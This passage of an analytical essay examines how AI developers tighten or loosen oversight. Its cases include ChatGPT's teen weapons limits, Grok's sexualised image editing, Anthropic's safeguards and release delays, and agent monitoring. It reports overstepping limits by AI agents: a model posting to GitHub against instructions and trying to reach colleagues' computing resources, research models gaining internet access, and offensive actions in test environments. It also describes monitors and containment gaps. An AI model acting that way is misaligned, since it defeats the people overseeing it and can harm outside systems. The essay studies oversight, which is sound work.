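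A developer can change any of these layers alone. For example, it can add a ban on fake nude images to the usage policy without retraining the model, or retrain the model to refuse more requests under the same policy. One layer can also become stricter while another becomes looser. Suppose the model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a filter catches 80% of the rest, so 2 get through. The developer then announces a better filter that catches 90%. If a new version of the model meanwhile refuses only 70 of the 100 requests, 3 get through, and the product is less safe despite the stricter filter.

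### ChatGPT's limits on violence and weapons

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looked harmless. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) points out that OpenAI's rules already prohibited help with planning violence and limited help that could lead teenagers to a weapon. Users of every age would get less detail about past mass attacks, including which weapons the attackers used and how they obtained them. ChatGPT would also be able to end a chat when a user seemed to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI might pause the account if this kept happening. The company expected to start introducing the measures within a few weeks.

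The events behind the announcement began in June 2025, when OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. The Korean lawyer 정 traces what followed in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (2026). In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not having alerted the police. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits that month, and students and school staff were among those who filed 30 more in September. The province sued on 21 September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

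OpenAI tightened oversight throughout this period. In July it began notifying parents with linked accounts when it banned their teenager over violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026). In August it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) discusses the launch alongside a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people.

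On 7 October Common Sense Media, a US child safety group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Its researchers had tried more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported failures in five key areas. New accounts linked to parents produced no alerts during test conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI disputed the findings and said much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active.

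The shooting was already public, so outsiders learned little about the danger from the October limits. They can learn more by comparing the limits with the failure. OpenAI had detected and banned the Tumbler Ridge account, and the dispute is over its decision not to call the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported the plaintiffs' claim that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this and says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher threshold for a referral.

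A lower threshold for referral might have changed that decision, but withholding information about weapons would not have. In its April post, OpenAI described its criteria as flexible enough to cover users who don't explicitly discuss a target, a means and a time. The post did not give the earlier criteria, so outsiders can't tell how much the criteria changed, if at all.

The rule for teenagers may also reflect doubts about detecting violent intent. A company that could reliably recognise such intent would have less need to withhold information from teenagers who show none. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes OpenAI acknowledging that it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably". But a developer that trusted its detection might write the same rule to give children a wider margin of safety.

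OpenAI promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report is supposed to explain how the company detects and responds to violence and other dangers, and how effective its safeguards are. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists figures that OpenAI did not commit to publishing, including referrals by country, banned accounts, automatically ended chats and the error rate of its age prediction.

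The only figure OpenAI gave in October was that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, and it gave no total for any earlier quarter. This choice of data matters because the number of referrals, like a platform's removal count, would rise if users made more threats, if detection improved or if staff lowered their threshold.

Individual referrals can be hard to judge too. OpenAI linked to news of a case in Brazil where police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from the child. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

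### Grok's image editing

In December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok. On the social network X, users could reply to somebody's photo with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Many asked it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

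The first restriction came on 9 January 2026, when Grok's image features on X became available only to paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported the argument that subscribers are easier to identify because their card details are on file, but also reported that experts, regulators and victims objected that the restriction was no solution. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without subscribing.

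Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed a day later. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, announced an investigation on 12 January, and California announced one on 14 January. Later that day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users. X also said it would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

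Journalists quickly found gaps, because X had apparently closed one route to the image editor and left another open. The following afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter a picture by clicking on it and choosing an edit button. In Britain, Grok might refuse a direct request, but TechSpot relayed a report by The Verge that free accounts could still undress images of real women through X's apps and website.

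Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and one another, telling it that the people shown had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts, so a developer could evidently build a system that refused them. However, the reporters noticed that Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualised images.

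It is harder to measure how much the number of intimate images fell, because researchers counted different things. The New York Times's (2026) conservative estimate covered only images of women. After the restrictions, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied public conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied.

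| Source | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | nine days before the restrictions | images most likely sexualising women | at least 41% of 4.4 million images |
| Engadget, on the Center's estimate | 29 December to 9 January | images sexualising men, women or children | about 65% of 4.6 million images |
| Irish Examiner, on the Reuters tests | 14–16 January | reporters' prompts that produced a sexualised image | 45 of 55 |
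| Irish Examiner, on the Reuters tests | 27–28 January | the same | 29 of 43 |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | conversations with an explicit request that Grok fulfilled | 3.05% of 50,041 image conversations |

The earlier percentages are shares of images and the last is a share of conversations, so these figures don't show a fall from 65% to 3%. Fontana and colleagues also used a narrower definition, which excluded sexualised pictures that nobody had explicitly requested. A vision-language model, which analyses pictures and text together, first flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them.

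Another 1,436 conversations were left out because their images were no longer available; X may have removed them. Even if all of them had contained an intimate image, the share would have stayed below 6%. The gap between the earlier and later figures is wide enough that the public account probably improved considerably, which fits what the Reuters reporters saw.

Still, the confirmed cases came from the account that X said it had fixed more than a month before. They appeared throughout the period, so a brief lapse can't explain them. X's announcement had named bikinis, yet requests to replace clothing with swimwear featured in only 5.2% of the cases. Requests for sexualised outfits in general, such as bunny suits, featured in 54.1%, and requests to remove clothing or increase nudity in 42.2%. If xAI had blocked the most notorious requests and users had found substitutes, we would expect this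 pattern. But without the same breakdown for early January, nobody can tell whether users changed what they asked for.

X could also have suspended the most active users, a remedy that didn't involve the image generator. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. Suspending those nine early on could have prevented up to about 300 cases in the sample, provided they didn't open new accounts.

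Grok's fault was already public, so the restrictions are mainly evidence about xAI and X. The companies first kept the feature but limited it to paying users. An audit by Lefkowitz, which Fontana and colleagues cite, argued that this made money from the feature without addressing the risk. X announced the broader restriction only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. This order suggests that outside pressure was a major reason for the broader restriction, though engineers may also have needed those five days to build something better than a paywall.

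### Access limits from Washington

In mid-2026 the US government got two developers to restrict access to their strongest models. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 to the public and was keeping the related Mythos 5 from general release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company in a letter that it needed a federal licence before any "foreign persons", including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic took both models offline.

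Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* reported that Amazon's chief executive had told officials that users could allegedly get around Fable's safeguards. Cybersecurity experts called the concern overblown, saying the model had only identified vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, which defenders also want it to do. Anthropic argued that all leading models could be tricked in similar ways.

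The shutdown was much broader than the order. According to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*, summarizing Bloomberg's reporting, Anthropic had no clean way to separate users by nationality, so it could keep foreigners out only by restricting Americans' access too. Anyone who judged the danger by the number of people who lost access would have overestimated it.

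Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually, and the company began with a small group of testers. An anonymous source told Axios that officials had asked for the delay because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The restriction applied at launch rather than to a product already in use, but OpenAI had planned a faster release. It accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it the normal procedure.

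Both cases show fairly directly that officials feared attackers would use the models for hacking. They are weaker evidence of a fault in either system, because the officials relied at least partly on reports whose accuracy other experts disputed. Politics also complicates the Anthropic case, because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance of US citizens or for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. An administration already hostile to Anthropic might have needed less evidence to act.

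OpenAI had no comparable quarrel and still faced limits, which suggests that the limits were partly due to worry about the models' abilities. Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, perhaps partly because of the quarrel and perhaps partly because Fable was already in public use.

By November 2026 both companies had released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so neither limit became a lasting ban on public access to models this capable. These releases don't establish that officials had changed their minds about the danger. OpenAI had said in the summer that it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for releasing models, and such a process, once agreed, could have replaced the emergency limits even if officials were still worried.

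### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model. The third level of its safety framework was for models that could substantially help someone obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In internal tests, Opus 4 was better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model belonged at the third level, but had not established that it did, and described the stricter safeguards as precautionary and provisional.

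The new safeguards included classifiers that screened both requests and answers for weapons-related content, better detection of attempts to bypass the rules, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Because they arrived with a new model, they count as a tightening only relative to Anthropic's earlier systems.

Safeguards added as a precaution are weaker evidence of danger than safeguards added after a confirmed finding. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous. One developer adds safeguards only after confirming a danger, which it does for 60% of the dangerous models and, by mistake, for 2% of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 30, and a model that gets the safeguards has a 77% chance of being dangerous. Another developer adds them whenever it can't rule the danger out, which happens with 95% of the dangerous models and 30% of the harmless ones. The likelihood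 ratio is then about 3.2, and a model that gets the safeguards has a 26% chance of being dangerous. The second developer's safeguards cover more of the dangerous models, but outsiders learn much less about any single model from seeing them.

Anthropic left itself the option of moving Opus 4 back to the lower level if further tests cleared it. It then made the classifiers more precise. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, also at the third level, Anthropic reported that the classifiers were producing half as many false alarms as at the launch of Opus 4. This eased the restrictions on people with innocent questions about biology, without necessarily making it easier to get answers to dangerous ones.

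By the time Anthropic introduced the safeguards, which tightened the rules for customers, it had relaxed one of its own promises about them. In 2023 it had committed to defining the fourth level, including the tests that would give early warning of it, before it reached the third. The framework in force in May 2025 contained general thresholds for the fourth level but not those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

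### One revision in two directions

Usage policies can tighten and relax in a single revision. Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect on 15 September 2025, is a good example.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Revised policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | no separate section on attacks against computers and networks | a section listing prohibited attacks on computers, networks and infrastructure | tightening |
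| Politics | a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content | a ban on deceptive or disruptive uses and on targeting voters | relaxing |
| Legal, financial and employment uses | human review and disclosure of AI use, without a clear exemption for business customers | the same duties, but only where consumers see the output | relaxing, which Anthropic called a clarification |
| Law enforcement | a complicated set of exceptions | plainer wording with the same uses allowed | none intended |

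Anthropic connected the section on hacking with the spread of agents that can operate a computer, so the most likely causes of that change are greater capability and wider use. It relaxed the political clause after users complained that the ban also blocked policy research and civic education. Recording the revision as a single tightening would omit the relaxed clause, and offsetting one change against the other would show no change.

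Even a clause-by-clause comparison shows only how the policy's text changed. Anthropic can change its policy without retraining the model, so a campaign worker who read the new political clause might find that the model still refused to draft a leaflet. The model may also have refused to help with most of the listed attacks long before the policy named them. To learn whether anything changed for users, a researcher would have to send the same requests before and after the policy took effect.

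### Protecting the company or its users

One objection to all these rules is that they protect the company from liability more than they protect anyone else. A company can add a clause to its usage policy at almost no cost, then cite it in court as evidence that it had forbidden the misuse. OpenAI announced its limits on violence while facing at least 38 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, and the new limits did not address the decision at the centre of those suits.

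The objection may well be right about motives. If so, the rules are weak evidence of a fault, much as a change required by law would be.

A company's rules can protect users even if it introduced them only because of outside pressure. The tests of Grok measured the effects of xAI's restrictions but did not establish why xAI introduced them. A similar test of ChatGPT could show whether teenagers still get practical information about weapons.

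Motive can affect results indirectly, though, by influencing which measures a company chooses. A company worried mainly about lawsuits may prefer measures that are easy to show a judge, and it may avoid searching for dangerous conversations. 정 argues that a company that searches for them could paradoxically bear more responsibility than one that never does, because a court may treat the company that searches as having control over the risk. If courts take that view, legal pressure could lead a company to write a stricter usage policy and monitor its users less. Reporting more users to the police is also legally risky, because under Korean privacy law a company that hands over conversations may have to defend its claim that someone's life was in urgent danger.

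One proposal is for companies to decide in advance what makes a threat specific and imminent enough to report and who decides, then to keep a record of each case that nobody can alter. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases are asking for the conversations and OpenAI's internal records of how it reached its decision.

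## Limits on AI agents and on the release of stronger models

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running code or opening web pages, and chooses each action based on the last result. A chatbot usually does harm only if somebody acts on what it writes, but an agent's mistakes can have effects before anyone reads its output, so developers have to supervise what it does as well as what it writes.

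### The settings that govern an agent

Tool permissions determine which programs, files and accounts an agent can use. A coding agent might be allowed to read a whole project but change only one folder. Internet access determines whether an agent can reach anything beyond its own computer. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain mistakes. Confirmation usually takes the form of an approval prompt, for instance before an agent deletes a database. Monitoring covers the record of the agent's actions, and some monitors can stop the agent's work.

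Many of these controls check one action at a time, blocking it if the rules forbid it and asking the user to approve it if it is sensitive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this stops working for agents that run for hours or days, because every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. For instance, an agent told to free up disk space might delete old backups one at a time until none were left.

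### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's post of 20 July 2026 is about an unreleased model built to work by itself for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane.

OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company and saw failures that its tests had not covered. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the model was told to post its benchmark results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for a submission on the public code site GitHub, and the model made one. Pausing the model could prevent more incidents but couldn't undo this one. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other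 participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries credited it.

The company did pause access, and made four changes before restoring it:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model further, partly so that it would remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.
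- It gave users a better view of what the agent had done.

The further training is meant to repair the model and the monitor tightens oversight of it, so even a sharp fall in incidents would not show which of them had worked.

OpenAI then re-ran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing resources. The post gives no catch rate, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the re-runs. The situations also came from known failures, whereas OpenAI had paused the model because of failures it had not foreseen.

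After these tests, OpenAI restored limited internal access to the model. When the post was published, the model had been back in use for several weeks without any serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately made the first version conservative and kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards".

Outsiders would need the catch rate before and after the tuning to check that last claim. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sessions contain a serious unwanted action, and that a cautious monitor pauses 200 sessions and catches 9 of the 10. If the tuned version pauses only 50 sessions and still catches 9, users get the same protection with a quarter of the interruptions. If it catches only 6, missed cases rise from 1 to 4, but users would be just as pleased.

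### Hugging Face and a second pause

In the same month, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises what OpenAI published on 18 November about its response. The incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools.

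The strictest limits apply during research. OpenAI trains models without live internet access, and if one reaches the internet anyway, an automated system alerts security staff and pauses the work. When staff order a halt, a system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The most capable research models also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable, because a crash would otherwise leave them running with nobody able to stop them.

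From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because its monitors had detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. The company investigated and closed the gap. The incident reflects badly on OpenAI's containment but fairly well on its monitoring. With weaker monitors, the company might have missed the access and had no pause to report.

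### One model or several

OpenAI's July post is about one model, though the company says it restored access to "models with long-horizon capabilities". EconoTimes does not name the model in the Hugging Face incident, and describes the one in September only as a research model. It also reports that OpenAI held back several models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and names one, GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither source establishes whether the long-running model from July was involved in the later events.

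But the concern extends beyond one model. OpenAI applied its new monitoring to nearly everything it runs, which would be an odd response to a problem with only one system. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, also recalls a summer of similar escapes from test environments, which involved Google's and Meta's models as well as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

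The incidents Anthropic found in its own test records involved three models: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for general release.

The incidents involving the three models had a common cause. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents, all in evaluations built by that partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

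Yet the faulty setup doesn't fully explain the behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, since the models kept to the exercise they had been given and sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems reasonable, but it is less reassuring for a security firm that gives an agent hacking exercises and might make the same mistake with its network settings.

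In October 2026 Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Cutting the connection protects outside websites even when a monitor misses something, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because many customers run agents with internet access. OpenAI had pointed out the gap between test conditions and actual use in July, and failures that appeared only in use had led to its own pause. A developer that tightens its testing environment may therefore learn less about how the released product will behave.

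### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic, the company he leads, had already taken. Three of these steps were delays, which affected public release, internal use and pretraining. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Johnson quotes the passages on public release and internal use, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the one on pretraining.

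| What Anthropic limited | Stated reason | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
| Employees' use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic wanted better protection of the model's weights and better alignment | January at the earliest, later if progress is too slow |

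News coverage often merged these delays. Johnson's article applies the six weeks to the release, but in the essay they apply to pretraining, and the release pause has no fixed length. The title of Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, is closer to the essay. Someone compiling a history of oversight from the headlines could easily record one six-week delay and miss the open-ended one.

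The release pause and the training delay also had different reasons. Anthropic paused releases because it had found its classifiers inadequate, so it was admitting a weakness in a specific safeguard. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei saying that the training delay followed neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one. The release pause covered only new models, so customers kept the ones they already had.

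A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the training delay from an ordinary work cycle. A company that has just finished pretraining a model may spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause, which may be true but is a weak check. The delay also sets progress back by less than six full weeks. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale research has continued and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

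Staff transfers would be harder to fake. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what it calls employee-like access. If that access includes training schedules, the evaluators could confirm whether the delay displaced work Anthropic had actually planned.

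Outsiders have reason to want confirmation, because the announcement may have benefited Anthropic commercially. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. If investors reward voluntary tightening, a developer has a motive to announce it even when little is wrong. However, one morning's share price is weak evidence that delay is profitable, and Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

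Anthropic also had to consider its reputation. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei also hopes that rivals will copy what Anthropic does. These motives help explain why he announced these particular measures in an essay that argues for similar ones in law, but they don't make the account of the classifiers false.

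### What a named trigger adds

The developers gave the causes of these changes themselves, whereas outsiders have to infer the causes of most changes to chatbots and cars from timing and circumstances. OpenAI wrote that its tests had missed important failures, and Anthropic wrote that its classifiers had fallen short. Both admissions are fairly believable because they are embarrassing. They also help readers see which remedy fits. OpenAI's controls had judged actions one at a time, so it made sense to add a monitor for whole sequences, but adding only more approval prompts would have been a reason to worry.

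The developer chooses which incidents to describe. OpenAI's July post gives two examples of the behaviour that led to the pause. On 18 November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments. The state may be counting different things from the events in the post. Still, someone reading only the post could not tell whether its two examples were most of the problem or a small part of it. OpenAI also did not state in the post how many sessions the model ran, so even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate.

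OpenAI lets employees flag incidents for possible publication, and disagreements go to its Safety Advisory Group. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, this internal group of company leaders also recommends what safeguards a model needs. Its members therefore help decide whether the public hears about failures of safeguards they may have recommended.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a developer has ten incidents, fixes the underlying faults in six, and publishes five of those six because it prefers to write about problems it has solved. Readers will see a record in which every fault was fixed, when the real share is 60%. OpenAI and Anthropic may not select in this way, but they published much of their material about these pauses after they had at least partly dealt with the problem. OpenAI's July post announced the failure,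 the pause and the restored access together.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Oversight can also change form, as when a monitor replaces an approval step. Users can make a similar change themselves. A beginner with a coding agent might approve 40 commands in a session and never interrupt. After some months, the same person might approve routine commands in advance, answer 2 approval prompts, and stop the agent 3 times after noticing that it had misunderstood the task.

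Approval counts are weak evidence of how many harmful actions got through. A beginner might approve 40 commands and an experienced user only 2, which looks like much looser oversight. But the beginner may have approved all 40 without understanding them, and the experienced user may have followed the work closely or stopped watching. To compare the two, a researcher would need to give both users the same tasks, plant some harmful actions, and count how many each user stopped in time.

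Unlike approval, an interruption often comes after the action has begun. That hardly matters when the agent is editing a file that the user can restore, but it matters a great deal when the agent is sending money or publishing a document, as OpenAI's GitHub case showed. It might be sensible to keep approval prompts for irreversible actions and rely on monitoring for the rest. Anyone assessing such a change would need to know which prompts were removed, since removing 38 prompts about editing files may matter less than removing one about payments.

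Developers also handle alarms differently. OpenAI's monitor pauses the session and lets the user resume it, while the classifier that Anthropic uses in its own tests ends the task. Ending the task wastes more work when the alarm is false. Letting the user resume preserves the work but relies on the user to check carefully first, which becomes less likely if most alarms are false. OpenAI could therefore make its monitor safer as well as less annoying by reducing false alarms, provided the monitor still catches the serious cases.

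### One model's trajectory and a developer's

The release pause is part of how Anthropic's oversight changes from one model to the next. Oversight can tighten across successive models while loosening for any one of them, or the reverse.

Suppose a company's first agent needs approval for 10 kinds of action at launch and 5 a year later. Its second agent goes from 12 to 7, and its third from 14 to 9. The company has relaxed oversight of every agent after launch, but it has also launched each new agent with tighter oversight than the last. A record that mixed these two comparisons would show the number going up and down for no apparent reason.

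Developers often plan to be stricter with stronger models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

A filter that was good enough for one model may not be good enough for a stronger one. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and the filter misses 1% of the requests, so 10 get through. If the model is weak and its help leads to a successful attack 1% of the time, the expected number of attacks is 0.1. If a stronger model's help succeeds 20% of the time, the same filter allows 2. To bring the number back to 0.1, the developer needs a filter that misses 1 request in 2,000 instead of 1 in 100, even though the older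 model is as safe as before.

Anthropic's explanation of the release pause fits this pattern, because the company measured its classifiers against the standard that "more capable models require". The pause is therefore evidence that Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger and that its safeguards have not kept up with them, not that the models already on sale were unsafe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) had cited a drastic acceleration in AI progress since about the summer as one reason to slow down.

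Other developers held models back at about the same time. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and on 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. When three competitors do this within a few months, rising capability is a more plausible explanation than three unrelated faults. They may also have been responding to one another, or to the government, which had pressed for limits on access that summer.

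A limit on a new model does sometimes reveal something about an old one. While preparing the new model, a developer may discover a method of misuse that works on both. One sign of this would be that the developer also adds the new safeguard to the old model. If Anthropic improves its classifiers and uses them only for the next release, the higher standard is probably enough to explain the pause. If it also adds them to its existing models soon afterwards, outsiders should raise their estimate of how much misuse the old classifiers were missing, though perhaps not by much, since the company may simply prefer to run one version everywhere.

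## How much of the change outsiders can see

Outsiders can learn from a tightening only if they find out about it. If Anthropic added its improved classifiers to models already on sale and told nobody, this would be a silent update, which is a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour and that the developer doesn't publicly disclose.

Unannounced updates weaken every inference from a developer's record. In the earlier example, where outsiders heard of every tightening, a year without one lowered the estimated chance of a serious fault from 10% to about 5%. If they hear of only one tightening in four, a year with no reported tightening lowers it only to about 9%.

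### What nine companies disclose about their models

In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard for nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions, such as whether a company's release notes cover changes to safety filters. The evidence came from public documents, contract terms and ordinary use of each company's API, the interface through which programmers send requests to a model.

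One rater scored all nine companies and recorded a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. This check is weaker than a second, independent scoring because the co-author started from the first rater's answers. Where all nine companies scored zero, the researchers also searched for counterexamples.

| What an outsider could find | Companies |
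|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on how the behaviour of existing versions changed | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes flagged in those notes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
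| A way to confirm that the system in service is the one tested | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |

The count is uncertain because the study gives four companies in words but three in the score beside them. The companies averaged 16.4 of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list, so the rater could not check some of its features directly.

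Most of these companies publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders lack a way to connect it to the system people are using. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Programmers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to making the connection when it stated that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest results from several internal versions. Even so, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the weights, instructions and classifiers now in service are the ones it tested.

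A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek released ten versions under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, but it listed them publicly.

Content policies also aren't tied to specific model versions. If a model begins refusing more requests a month after its developer revises the policy, outsiders can't tell from the documents whether the developer applied the new policy to that model or changed something else. Only two of the nine companies flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes, so a history of tightening compiled from those notes would be nearly empty for the other seven, however often they had tightened oversight.

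The scorecard shows that most of these companies could make silent updates without leaving a public trace, but not how often they do. Better disclosure is at least partly feasible, because some hosting services, which run models for customers, already provide it. Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher can later check that the version is exactly the same. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs a model, which can affect the model's answers. But a company that keeps its instructions and classifiers secret would find it harder to let outsiders verify the whole system.

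### Following 710 commitments

Changes to safety frameworks are easier to study because anyone with the old and new texts can compare them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the frameworks of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of successive versions from the seven that had published more than one version.

Zhu compared commitments, meaning statements in which the developer binds itself to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"). Zhu followed each commitment into the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. With newly added commitments, this gave 710 entries. A change counted as material only if it altered the commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a test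 result.

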